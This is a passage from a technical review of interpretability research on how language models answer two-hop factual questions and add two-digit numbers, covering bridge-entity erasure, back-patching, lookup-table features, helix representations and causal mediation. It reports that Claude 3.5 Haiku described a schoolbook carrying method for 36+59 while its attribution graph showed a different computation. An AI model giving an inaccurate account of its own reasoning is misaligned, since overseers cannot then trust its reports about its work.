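Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token of the prompt back to the end of "Imagine", in windows of seven layers, to see whether the answer changed. They combined this with two checks for the bridge entity at the last token. In 71 to 97 per cent of queries, at least one of the three methods gave evidence that important information had moved between the two positions. This doesn't distinguish the stepwise path from a shortcut, because a shortcut would also have to move information between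 those positions, as in the Dallas prompt.

### Removing the bridge entity

*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test of use. It studies LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B on two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a dataset designed for studying how edits to facts spread.

They first confirmed with the logit lens that the bridge entity tends to peak in the middle layers, before the answer does. To erase it at a chosen layer, they took the logit lens scores for every word and lowered those of the bridge entity's tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary, leaving the others unchanged. They then calculated a vector that would produce the altered scores as nearly as possible, put it into the forward pass and ran the later layers. In both models, erasing the bridge entity between about layers 15 and 20 lowered the probability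 of the correct final answer. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

This is evidence that the model uses the erased information, because the researchers only removed something the model had computed itself. The Dallas experiments instead pushed features to negative values and added features the model had not computed for the prompt. Random tokens are a weak control, however, because erasing "France" may also disturb what the vector encodes about Europe or countries in general. Erasing another country would be a fairer control. The result also does not show that the stepwise path is the only one. Li and colleagues measured the fall in the answer's probability averaged over the dataset, so a shortcut could still provide part of the support for an answer.

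### What wrong answers reveal

Some mistakes are more informative than correct answers because the stepwise path and the shortcut would lead to different words. Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. The right answer is England, the home of association football, but the model answered Italy. The logit lens showed association football only faintly in the middle layers, and the signal for Italy rose much as it did when the model was asked for Chinaglia's own home country. The model seems to have linked Chinaglia directly to a country.

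They sorted the errors on 200 two-hop examples and attributed 12 per cent to shortcuts of this kind. In another 36 per cent, the model stopped halfway. For example, when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, it answered "France". The other groups were answers in which the model had lost track of the bridge entity (15 per cent) and answers only loosely related to that entity, such as Los Angeles for the capital of the United States (14 per cent).

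Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a similar pattern with a different word order. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is" and checked which of three people it ranked highest. On 568 questions about people, it ranked the correct answer (Leopold) highest in 52.3 per cent of cases, the bridge entity (Maria, the mother) in 42.4 per cent, and the answer to the question without its middle step (Constanze, Mozart's own wife) in 5.3 per cent. The last figure probably understates the influence of shortcuts, because they had already removed questions open to shortcuts.

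Stopping at the bridge entity is therefore much more common than skipping it, at least in these samples. This is fairly strong evidence that the first hop takes place, because the model could hardly keep answering with Mozart's mother unless it had identified her. It also means that a strong bridge entity can lead to a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues traced which neurons raised the score of the prediction, and at which layers and positions. The vector at "mother" had more influence on the output in the failed cases than in the successful ones.

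Their explanation depends on word order. A transformer's vector at one position can use only the words up to that point, so the vector at "mother" cannot include the later request for a spouse. The model therefore prepares "Maria" as an answer there, as it would for the one-hop prompt "Mozart's mother is". When the last position collects this information, around layer 28 of 32, it receives Maria both as the person to look up and as a candidate for the next word. The few remaining layers raise Leopold's score a little and Maria's a good deal more.

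### Giving the second hop more layers

Biran and colleagues had proposed a related cause. Models seem to look up facts about a person mostly in their early and middle layers, so if the first hop finishes late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact the second hop needs. The timings support this only in part. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failed queries than in successful ones, by three layers in the 8B LLaMA 3 but by a fraction of a layer in the 7B LLaMA 2. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

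They tested the idea by back-patching: they ran a failed query, saved the vector at one position from a later layer, then reran the query with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The early layers could then process the result of the first hop. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers led to the right answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, the figure was 39 per cent for patches at the end of the first hop and 47 per cent for patches at the last token.

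These success rates count a query as solved if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some successes could come from a disturbance that happened to tip the model towards an answer it already ranked second. The finding that all the originally correct queries stayed correct has the same weakness, since only one pair had to leave the answer intact. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as a way to analyse models, not yet as a practical method. The results still make it likely that, in many failures, the model had stored the second fact but the ordinary pass did not retrieve it.

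Yu and colleagues turned the same idea into a trained component called back attention. In ordinary attention, a layer reads other positions as they stand at that layer. In back attention, the model completes one pass, and a low layer then reads what higher layers produced at every position. The result is added to the low layer's input, and the model reruns the layers above. The researchers inserted the component at layer 6 of existing models and trained only the new part. Accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions rose from 11.5 to 47.8 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8 to 40.1 per cent in Mistral 7B. For the Mozart prompt, the last position learned to draw mainly on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where the late result of the first hop should appear according to the explanation.

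Part of the gain may come from the training on such questions rather than from back attention itself. An experiment with small networks trained from scratch on sums gives a cleaner comparison. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8 per cent, the same network with back attention 93.8 per cent, and a two-layer transformer 92.5 per cent. So back attention can stand in for a missing layer. Like back-patching, it shows what a model could do with more depth, but it cannot measure how much an unmodified model relies on the stepwise path.

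Li and colleagues repaired the model without a second pass. They ran each failed two-hop question, ran its second hop separately as a one-hop question that names the bridge entity, and copied single outputs from the second run into the first. Copying the attention outputs at the last token in layers 18 and 19 did most to restore the answer. These are among the layers where erasing the bridge entity did damage. They then edited the weights of that attention block so that its input from the two-hop question would produce its output from the one-hop question, while changing its outputs for other inputs as little as possible. After the edit, LLaMA-2-7B ranked the right answer above its original wrong one on 52.9 per cent of reworded questions, up from 35.7 per cent, and OpenAlpaca-3B did so on 70.5 per cent, up from 42.7 per cent.

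The edit seems to do more than insert a final answer that the copied output may already have contained, because it also affects answers to other questions. C. Auguste Dupin is a fictional French detective created by the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. An edit that used only the question about the creator's nationality also changed the model's answer about the city where the creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. Inserting "United States" would not do that, and the edit seems to have strengthened Poe as the bridge entity. In LLaMA-2-7B, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 127 per cent across such questions, which share the first hop but not the second.

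### Several candidate bridges at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, propose that the middle layers hold a range of candidates for the bridge entity and that the second hop acts on all of them together. The experiments described so far treat the bridge entity as a single thing that is present or absent. Shalev and colleagues used 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, divided into 14 types, such as the telephone calling code of the country where someone was born. The bridge entity is always a country.

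At each layer they read the scores of 117 countries with the logit lens. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the final scores of all the possible answers:

final scores of the answers ≈ Q × middle-layer scores of the countries.

Here Q is a table of weights that depends on the type of question but not on the celebrity. If a question about a capital makes France highly active and Belgium slightly active, Q should predict a high score for Paris and a modest one for Brussels. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores, on average across models and question types. For the first digit of calling codes in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, they explained 86 per cent. On average, the countries' middle-layer scores predicted the final answers better than the answers' own middle-layer scores did.

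If this is right, the model uses many stepwise paths in parallel to make a single prediction, one for each candidate. That would also fit what Arora and colleagues saw when they suppressed the Texas neurons and the model named the capitals of other states.

Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation. The regression would still succeed if a celebrity's name activated "France" by one path and "Paris" by a direct shortcut, with no step from the country to its capital. Two further tests make this less likely without ruling it out. The first used 100 invented names, for which the model can have stored no birthplace. Weights fitted on real celebrities still explained more than 30 per cent of the variation, though a French-sounding name might suggest both France and Paris. The second used questions about the colour of a celebrity's favourite fruit. Models have probably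 read little about celebrities' favourite fruits, yet the scores of fruits explained 45 per cent of the variation in the scores of colours. The second test is more persuasive because a model seems unlikely to have a ready-made link from a person to the colour of their favourite fruit.

### Two-step tasks

Most of these studies concern facts about people, places and works. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the same sequence in 15 tasks that combine two operations, some of which involve no facts about the world. In one, the input "fast" should produce "Slow", the opposite with a capital letter. Five worked examples precede each query, and none shows the intermediate result, such as "slow". They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

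The main experiment cut off the model's access to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. After a cut at an early layer, the model could not identify the task. After a cut at a middle layer, it often gave an intermediate result, such as "slow" instead of "Slow", and only a later cut left the full answer intact. As the cut moves later, accuracy on the intermediate result falls and accuracy on the final answer rises above it. The models thus seem to pick up the two parts of the task at different layers, usually the first part earlier.

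A second experiment tested whether the parts of a combined task are separable. Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the vector at the last token over 100 prompts for the combined task, then inserted the average into prompts that covered only one part and had no worked examples. They measured how much of the benefit of worked examples the vector recovered, with 1 meaning all of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score over six representative tasks was 0.66, but the two halves of a task often differed sharply. For the opposite-with-capital task, the vector scored 0.92 on finding opposites but only 0.24 on capitalising.

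Under the logit lens, the intermediate answer rose in the middle layers and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate result on an ordinary run, but it is less clear whether the model uses it. Cutting off the examples shows when the model learns what to do, but a model that lacked the second instruction would naturally carry out the first, whatever path it normally takes. In some tasks the two answers are also nearly the same word, so an early "slow" might be an unfinished "Slow" rather than a separate step. The translation tasks avoid this second problem, including the opposite-then-Spanish task, on which Khandelwal and Pavlick had also detected the intermediate word.

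The researchers note that they chose tasks whose parts are easy to tell apart, which helps produce the crossing lines. When they applied the method to 69 realistic prompts with several instructions each, output format requirements took effect rather abruptly between layers 17 and 20, while tone and content requirements took effect gradually and overlapped.

### When no bridge entity shows up

In all these studies, the researchers found no bridge entity for some correct answers. Those answers may have come from shortcuts, or the tool may have missed the bridge entity.

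The logit lens reads only output words, so it can miss a bridge entity that another method finds. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to extract the bridge entity from early layers where it did not rank among the lens's top words. A study can also miss the bridge entity because the model may assemble it at a token nobody examined. Li and colleagues criticise Yang and colleagues for scoring only the first token of each name, since "United Kingdom" and "United States" begin with the same token. Shalev and colleagues left out answers such as years because no single token clearly represents them.

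Patchscopes also misses information that is present, and Biran and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how often. When a model answers correctly, the answer must be present at the last token by the end of the pass, yet Patchscopes found it there in only 71 to 86 per cent of cases. In the 8B LLaMA 3, it found 74 per cent of the answers and 46 per cent of the bridge entities. If it missed bridge entities at the same rate as answers, the true share of queries with a bridge entity would be about 62 per cent (0.46 ÷ 0.74). The same calculation gives 94 per cent for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, an open research model. The remaining queries could involve shortcuts, or bridge entities in places and formats that Patchscopes reads less well than answers, and these data are not enough to tell which.

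Erasing the bridge entity doesn't settle whether the model uses the middle step either, because Li and colleagues' procedure removes only what the logit lens can detect. A representation in another format would survive, and the model could still use it to reach the same answer. Swapping whole vectors between two questions has a different problem. In the film-director task, where Khandelwal and Pavlick found no trace of the director, a vector taken from a different film would carry the film's identity along with anything the model had worked out about its director, and either could produce the new birth year.

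Researchers can also filter out questions that a model could answer through a shortcut. If no shortcut remains, a correct answer implies a stepwise path, even when no tool can read that path. Biran and colleagues' filter catches only shortcuts that work from a fragment of the question. If a model has stored "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" as one fact, it would fail on both fragments, and the question would pass the filter. SOCRATES, a later dataset, aims to exclude shortcuts more thoroughly, and researchers who train models on invented facts can control exactly which answers a model has had the chance to memorise.

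## How does a model add 36 and 59?

A shortcut and a stepwise path can each produce the whole answer to a two-hop question, but the paths researchers have found for addition mostly compute different parts of the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95 in a single forward pass. Ameisen and colleagues traced this prompt with the same kind of attribution graph used for the Dallas question, and Lindsey and colleagues examined the same features in other kinds of text.

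When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph shows a different procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do sums through a separate process.

### Operand plots

Labelling a feature from the texts that activate it works well for Texas but badly for arithmetic, because a page of figures gives few clues about which property of the numbers matters. Ameisen and colleagues therefore gave the model all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They drew the results for each feature as an operand plot, a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each cell shows the feature's activity for that pair, so the plot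 fully describes the feature's behaviour on sums of this size.

The shape of the pattern shows what the feature responds to. If it responds only to a first number near 36, the plot has a straight band parallel to one side. If it responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, the plot has a grid of isolated points ten apart. If it responds to sums near 92, the plot has a diagonal band, because the sum stays the same along that diagonal.

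### A rough sum and a last digit

In the graph for 36+59, features at each number represent its last digit, its exact value and its approximate size. These features feed one path that computes the last digit of the sum and others that estimate its size with low or moderate precision.

On the last-digit path, a feature for "ends in 9" activates a feature for adding a number that ends in 9. That activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the low-precision path, a feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. Together, the two paths activate features for sums ending in 95, which raise the score of "95".

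The estimate doesn't have to be very good. Of the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model picks the number with the correct last digit that lies closest to its estimate. If e is the estimate minus the true sum, then

answer = true sum + 10 × (e ÷ 10, rounded to the nearest whole number).

The answer is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate. An estimate of 92 is 3 too low but still gives the correct answer, 95. An estimate of 89 is 6 too low and gives 85, and an estimate of 101 is 6 too high and gives 105. The estimate can therefore miss by almost 5 without changing the answer, but a somewhat larger miss makes the answer wrong by exactly ten, with the last digit still correct.

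Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found this pattern of errors in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J got 19.5 per cent of two-digit sums wrong. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers, and of these, 45.7 per cent were ten too low and 27.9 per cent were ten too high.

To explain why GPT-J's answers are sometimes ten too low, Kantamneni and Tegmark point to the scores it gives to candidate answers, which rise and fall with a period of ten. The numbers ten above and ten below the right answer therefore also score highly, and a general tilt towards smaller numbers makes the low error more common. Forgetting to carry would also give an answer that is ten too low, but such errors should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, and a statistical test found no significant difference. The errors fit a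 model that gets the last digit right and the size wrong, although GPT-J may not add in the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Why the model needs a lookup table

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "lookup-table features" for the middle features on these paths, such as the one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". They argue that the network needs these features because no feature can detect an exact sum directly from the two numbers.

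The argument rests on the threshold that a feature's total input must exceed. When information about the two numbers arrives separately, that total has the form

total(a, b) = u(a) + v(b),

where u(a) is the contribution of the first number, v(b) is that of the second, and the threshold has already been subtracted, so the feature is active when the total is above zero. Now suppose a feature is meant to respond to every sum equal to 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. The totals must satisfy

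total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4),

because both sides consist of u(1), u(2), v(3) and v(4). If both totals on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too. The feature will therefore also respond to 1+3 or to 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

A lookup-table feature responds to only one combination of last digits. For example, it can receive strong inputs from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" but have a threshold that neither input can reach alone, which makes it an AND gate. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then respond to any of the ten pairs of last digits that produce a 5, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. Lindsey and colleagues compare these lookup-table features to the addition table for one-digit numbers that many people memorise.

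### Suppressing each path

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time, as in the Dallas experiments, and watched the others. Inhibiting the feature for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Inhibiting the features for the approximate size of the two numbers did the reverse. The researchers could therefore weaken each path separately, which they could not do with the two routes to "Austin" in the Dallas experiments.

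Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model confidently answer 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and gotten the last digit from 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" would give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The answer 98 also doesn't fit an estimate of 92, because 88 also ends in 8 and is closer. Under the simplified rule above, the model's overall estimate would have to be more than 93. That is plausible, because "near 92" is only a label for some of the features, and the path of moderate precision also contributes. Another result suggests that the size path is fairly precise. Suppressing the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over about five numbers, while a range of ten would be narrow enough for the last digit to determine the answer. Suppressing the features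 for sums ending in 95 spread the answers more widely.

To see whether the same structure handles other sums, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the connections between features that do not depend on the prompt. These are usually hard to interpret, because two features can be strongly connected without ever being active together. They kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, which removed most of the irrelevant connections. The remaining connections mostly ran from features for the individual numbers to lookup-table features, and from there to features for the sum.

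Some connections skip a stage. The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 raises the scores of numbers ending in 5 both directly and through the features for the sum. Low-precision features also directly raise the scores of numbers in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

### The same features in other calculations

Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contains no written sum, which would be unlikely if the model had simply memorised that 36+59 is 95. In a citation from the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active just before the year of publication. The model could predict that year, 1995, by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active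 in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

Sometimes the result of an addition is only a step towards the answer. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4+5 push the model to answer "9", as they would for a plain sum. Because the prompt contains a multiplication, they also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27. The same features therefore both help and hinder the correct answer. Other features, which represent the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

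This is a stepwise path like the one for two-hop questions, with 9 as the intermediate result instead of Texas. The model could also stop at the intermediate result, as Llama 2 7B often did with Mozart's mother. Lindsey and colleagues think that separate features for the type of expression may be a general way to reuse calculations without giving the intermediate result as the answer, but their evidence is a single graph.

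### A bag of heuristics in open models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models with public weights: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Its prompts were four tokens long, such as "226 - 68 =". The operand plots in the Haiku study follow its plots of individual neurons.

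They started with activation patching, copying the output of one attention head or MLP block at a time from a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =" and measuring how far the probability shifted from 158 to 38. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied one number or the operator to the last position. The MLP blocks in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the remaining effect. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activity only at the last position from layer 16 onwards.

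Next, they patched individual neurons in those MLP blocks. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on a given operation. Roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or lies in a certain range, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. Some neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because each neuron raises the correct answer's score only slightly, and the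 model selects that answer through their combined effect.

The researchers classified each neuron by finding the prompts on which it most raised the score of the correct answer and comparing them with the prompts to which a rule applied. They counted the neuron as following the rule if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent, which is a fairly loose standard. They could classify 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They had defined the rules themselves after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that the categories may reflect human habits of thought.

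The stronger evidence comes from ablation, or switching neurons off. Ablating all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other sums. Accuracy did not fall further because several rules apply to each sum, and some neurons fail to respond to sums that their rule covers. In a second experiment, the researchers took a single sum and ablated the neurons that followed any of the rules that applied to it. This did far more damage than ablating the same number of neurons that followed other rules. The researchers could therefore use the numbers in a sum to predict which neurons the model needed to solve it.

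The bag of heuristics also gives wrong answers. The sums Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on sums to which few rules applied. In the failed sums, the neurons together contributed slightly less to the correct answer.

They also studied checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest at which it was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final model's neurons took on their rules gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their rules to the end already made up an average of 79 per cent of the total contribution from rule-following neurons. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint. They therefore found no sign that the model had first relied on another method, such as memorising sums, and then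 replaced it. They could not examine arithmetic before step 23,000 because the model was not yet good at it.

Arora and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for neurons whose contribution to the output depended on particular properties of the sum. They found one in layer 21 that tracks the sum's last digit and one in layer 28 that tracks its tens digit. They connect these neurons to the graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the same kinds of feature appeared with the transcoder. The features are therefore unlikely to be a product of the transcoder.

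### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark approached the problem from the other end, asking how the model represents the numbers themselves. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 10,000 two-digit sums. In each model, they could approximate the vector for a number a with

vector(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a table of fitted coefficients. Each pair of a cosine and a sine places the number on a circle that starts again after T steps. The plain a adds a straight line. A circle stretched out along a line is a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for the whole combination.

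A model that represents numbers like this can add them by adding angles, as the small network trained on modular addition does. On the circle with a period of 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees. The number 36 sits at 216 degrees, the same place as 6, and 59 sits at 324 degrees, the same place as 9. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, the name other researchers had given the small network's method.

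Replacing the vector for the first number in GPT-J with its fitted helix approximation tests whether the model uses the helix. The real vector raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34 points, the helix by up to 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. Removing only the helix from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

In GPT-J, attention heads mainly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the candidate answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. The evidence for the Clock therefore comes mostly from the inputs and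 outputs of those layers.

The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, since the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on that model's answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama's gated MLP blocks, which multiply two signals together, may allow other methods of addition. Gating also weakens the argument that models need lookup tables, because that argument assumes that a neuron only adds its inputs.

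The researchers suggest that a model might use circles because positions along a straight line are too imprecise for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 and tried to add numbers by adding positions along it. The line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation, but this method got fewer than 20 per cent of sums under 100 right, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J. The method fails so often because a tiny error in position is enough to give the neighbouring number. The circles with short periods correct such errors, much as the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku corrects a rough estimate.

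### One circuit for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third description, in which separate groups of neurons work out the units, tens and hundreds of the answer in parallel. The main tests used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. These models treat a number such as 578 as one token, so they must produce all its digits in a single forward pass.

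To find the neurons for the units digit, the researchers grouped addition problems by the last digits of the two numbers, so 157+431 and 237+361 belong together because both involve 7+1. They selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished the groups, and did the same for the other digits. To test the neurons for a digit, they ran one problem with those neurons' values copied from another. For example, 347+231 makes 578 and 261+512 makes 773, so copying only the units neurons from the second problem to the first should change the answer to 573.

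When Baeumel and colleagues transferred the neurons for the units digit in Llama 3 8B, the answer changed to the predicted number in 51 per cent of additions. The figure was 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the figures were only 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. These results are probably slightly too high, because they use the selection threshold that worked best in each case. Still, the probability of answers in which the wrong digit had changed rose much less than that of the predicted answers, so each group of neurons is fairly specific to its digit.

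Carrying is a difficulty for this account because it makes the tens depend on the units. The main experiments avoided sums with carrying, but a further test of Llama 3 8B transferred the units neurons from such a sum. The units of 347+415 make 12, so transferring the units neurons from that sum into 347+231 should give 582 if the carried 1 comes with them and 572 if it doesn't. The probability of answers without the carry rose far more than that of answers with it. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model probably works out the carry elsewhere.

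### How far the accounts agree

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe what the models do. Nikankin and colleagues found their heuristics in GPT-J and Pythia, the same two models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the Clock. A neuron that responds to even numbers can also be described as reading the circle with a period of 2. The table shows how each account describes the two pieces of information the model needs.

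| Account | Last digit of the sum | Size of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues | Features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and "the sum ends in 5" | Features for approximate numbers and for "the sum is near 92" |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons for remainders | Neurons for ranges, such as 150 to 180 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 | Circle with a period of 100 and a straight line |
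| Baeumel and colleagues | Units neurons | Tens and hundreds neurons |

Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. Their lookup-table features turn information about the two numbers into information about the sum, so they might be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. This is uncertain because the two groups studied different models. Baeumel and colleagues similarly suggest that heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits. Among the neurons most sensitive to each digit, they found one for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They looked at only a small sample and call the finding preliminary.

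Some differences between the accounts are substantive. A few of the important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, and circles cannot describe these features. The accounts also disagree about how the model handles the tens digit. If it estimates the size of the whole sum, the estimate already includes any carry. If it adds the tens separately, it must add the carry afterwards, and errors of ten should be more common in sums that involve carrying. The error test in GPT-J found no sign of that pattern, which favours the estimate. However, Baeumel and colleagues tested other models and could change the tens digit without changing the hundreds, which is hard to explain with a single rough estimate.

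The two studies also differ in how many neurons they identified. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each layer, while Baeumel and colleagues assigned an average of about 60 per cent in Llama 3 8B to a digit circuit. Much of this gap probably comes from how they selected neurons. Nikankin and colleagues kept neurons that had a large effect on the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues kept those whose activity varied with a digit, whether or not the answer depended on them.

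### What would count as a shortcut in addition?

Either path to "Austin" might be enough by itself, but neither path for 36+59 is enough alone. The last-digit path cannot distinguish 95 from 85, and the size path cannot reliably distinguish 95 from 94. Each half of the task still has some duplication. Paths of low and moderate precision both estimate the size, and a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit. This duplication may partly explain why ablating a single type of heuristic leaves most answers correct.

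The nearest equivalent of the Dallas shortcut would be a memorised sum, such as a feature that responds only to 36+59 and directly promotes "95". In an operand plot, it would appear as a single dot, or as two dots if it also responded to 59+36. Such a feature would not be surprising for one-digit numbers, because there are only 100 sums to store. A lookup-table feature for 4+5 is more or less a memorised sum when the prompt is "4+5=", but in (4 + 5) * 3 it provides an intermediate step, so whether it belongs to a shortcut depends on the prompt.

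Models might also memorise common two-digit sums, such as 50+50, but the methods in these studies would tend to miss that. Ameisen and colleagues excluded features that were active on fewer than 10 of the 10,000 sums from their analysis of general connections. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their average effect across many prompts, which would put a neuron that matters for only one sum near the bottom. The small set of highly ranked neurons was still enough to preserve most of the model's performance, so memorised sums probably contribute little to typical prompts. A direct test would be to suppress both the last-digit path and the size path on familiar sums and see whether the model still answers correctly.

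### Automatic labels miss the structure

Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours, so several groups have tried to automate it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to label graphs from Gemma-2 2B. For each feature, GPT-5 mini wrote a short description based on five texts that strongly activate the feature and the words the feature promotes. It then sorted the descriptions into groups.

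On 100 questions like the Dallas one, this method produced a group for the unstated state or country in 97 cases. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, so the labels identified something the model used. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, and almost none of them described an arithmetic mechanism.

The annotation procedure may explain much of the difference. Texts that activate a Texas feature tend to mention Texas, but texts that activate the feature for 6 and 9 include journal citations and astronomical tables, which have in common a calculation that nobody wrote down. An operand plot makes that calculation immediately visible, but the annotating model had no such plot. Patel and colleagues similarly note that people use more than example texts to interpret a graph. Gemma 2 models also read and write numbers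 one digit at a time, so they need only the next digit of the answer in each forward pass. In Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum but none for the units digit. Some of the structure found in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore not exist in the same form in Gemma 2 2B.

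## How can each path's share of an answer be measured?

The Dallas experiments showed that the stepwise path matters, but not how much of the support for "Austin" comes through Texas and how much comes straight from "Dallas". To estimate each path's share, researchers compare the model's output with and without that path. The estimate depends on how they remove the path, which other parts of the model are still active, and whether they measure the output in logits or probabilities.

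### Total, direct and indirect effects

The usual definitions of each path's share come from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches, and those patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this idea to language models, with a neuron or an attention head as the mediator. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any conditions they choose, whereas medical researchers cannot observe one patient both with and without the drug.

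In a worked example from a study of gender bias, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 per cent of the time and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The direct effect is the proportional change when the word changes but the mediator keeps its "nurse" value. The indirect effect is the proportional change when "nurse" stays in the prompt but the mediator is set to its "man" value.

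The same definitions fit the Dallas question, with the state features as the mediator. Let Y(city, state) be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" when the prompt names one city and the researcher sets the state features to the values they take for a given state. Then

total effect = Y(Oakland, California) − Y(Dallas, Texas)

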